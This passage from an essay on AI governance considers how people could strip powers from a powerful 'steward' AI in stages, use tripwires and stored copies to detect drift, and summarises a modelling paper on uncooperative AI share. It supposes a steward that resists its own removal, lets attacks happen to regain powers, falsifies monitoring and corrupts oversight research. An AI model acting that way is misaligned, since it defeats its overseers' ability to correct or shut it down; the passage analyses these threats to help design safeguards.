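This changes how certain they need to be. The 1 per cent threshold came from treating a premature ending as 99 times as bad as a needless year of stewardship. If people could undo the removal of one power within a week, removing it too early might be only nine times as bad as keeping it needlessly for a year. They could then go ahead once the probability that the removal was premature fell below 10 per cent.

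People should first take back the powers that would help the steward prevent its own removal, such as buying chips, training its successors and running the monitoring network. Next they should take back the jobs that human teams have shown they can do, and last any protection for which people have no substitute. A steward that lost its protective powers first but kept control of the monitoring would be less useful and harder to remove.

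Stages also give everybody time to react. Rivals can see which protection will disappear next, and an attack might get through because the humans and the steward each thought the other was responsible for stopping it. A steward might also try to use one power to do what it could no longer do under another. When a 30-day limit on Trump's control of the police in Washington, D.C., was approaching in 2025, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control, although Goitein points out that none of the 137 powers available in a national emergency covers the city's police.

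If people can restore one of the steward's powers after an attack, the steward may have a reason to let an attack happen. One partial remedy is to restore powers for only 30 days at a time, and to have humans investigate the attack before deciding on a longer period.

### Needless or useless?

A sceptic might say that tripwires are pointless, because a trustworthy steward will leave without one when the danger has passed, and an untrustworthy steward will defeat any tripwire people set.

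The argument leaves out stewards that are neither perfectly reliable nor able to defeat every safeguard. A sincere steward might overestimate a danger because of a flaw in its training that nobody, including the steward, had noticed. Independent measurements could correct the mistake, and a sincere steward would welcome them. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes hypothetical AIs that know their own values have gone wrong and are honest enough to hand power back for that reason, but such an AI would need some way to discover the problem.

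A steward might also be untrustworthy but able to tamper with only some of the monitoring. Most of the formal results on compromised sensors concern attackers like this, who control only some of the meters. A steward that could falsify satellite analysis but not a paper record in a locked building would have to behave better than it otherwise would, or risk exposure. People wouldn't know which sort of steward they had, so they would learn something from how it behaved under safeguards that a steward with limited control would probably trigger if it cheated.

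Gradual change is perhaps the most realistic possibility. Human institutions drift without any single decision to abuse power. The emergency that President Bush declared after the attacks of 2001 was later used to provide troops for the war in Iraq, and in 2017 Trump used it to address a shortage of air force pilots. A steward could drift too, especially if it helped train its own successors.

EleutherAI's 2026 paper *Dynamical models of AI governability* is an attempt to model this kind of drift, as a step towards an early-warning system for losing control of AI. It divides the work AI does to build future AI into two pools. Cooperative work tends to produce systems that help people oversee AI, while uncooperative work tends to produce systems that are harder to oversee and correct. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident. Audits find some of the misbehaviour,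 and developers correct some of what the audits find.

Under the model's central assumptions, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent, well above the 10 per cent that EleutherAI treats, somewhat arbitrarily, as high risk. The 25 per cent isn't much use as a forecast, because the assumptions are so uncertain that either a safe outcome or a takeover is plausible. In the model, control isn't lost at any single moment. In the fastest failures, the uncooperative share passes 20 per cent about five months after AI starts contributing as much as humans do to building AI. In a typical failure, it takes about 1.4 years. If a steward could change that quickly, an annual renewal vote might come too late.

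Observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but uncooperative systems also weaken the supervision. Every good path in the model therefore has a bad path that looks almost the same.

EleutherAI suggests preserving old models and testing them again with newer audits. If the new audits keep finding misbehaviour that earlier ones missed, people have been underestimating the problem. Published reports on Anthropic's models provide some support for this, since newer audits found more misbehaviour in the same models. People could store a copy of the steward every few months on machines it couldn't reach, and test the copies the same way. They would learn about problems late, but the steward couldn't change how its earlier copies behaved.

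EleutherAI hopes only for an early-warning system that gives reliable readings while uncooperative systems are much the weaker side, and that warns people before this changes. Once it changes, the uncooperative systems might be able to corrupt the research that the monitoring depends on. EleutherAI doesn't claim to have built a working version of this system.

Whether a steward would fall within that limit depends on how people built it. If it consisted of thousands of separate systems and a few per cent of them had drifted, the others could help people find and correct the problem. If it was a single system that had drifted and held most of the world's computing power, the uncooperative side would already be stronger. The sceptic would then be right that the tripwires were useless, and people would have needed to act while the steward was still weak enough to stop.
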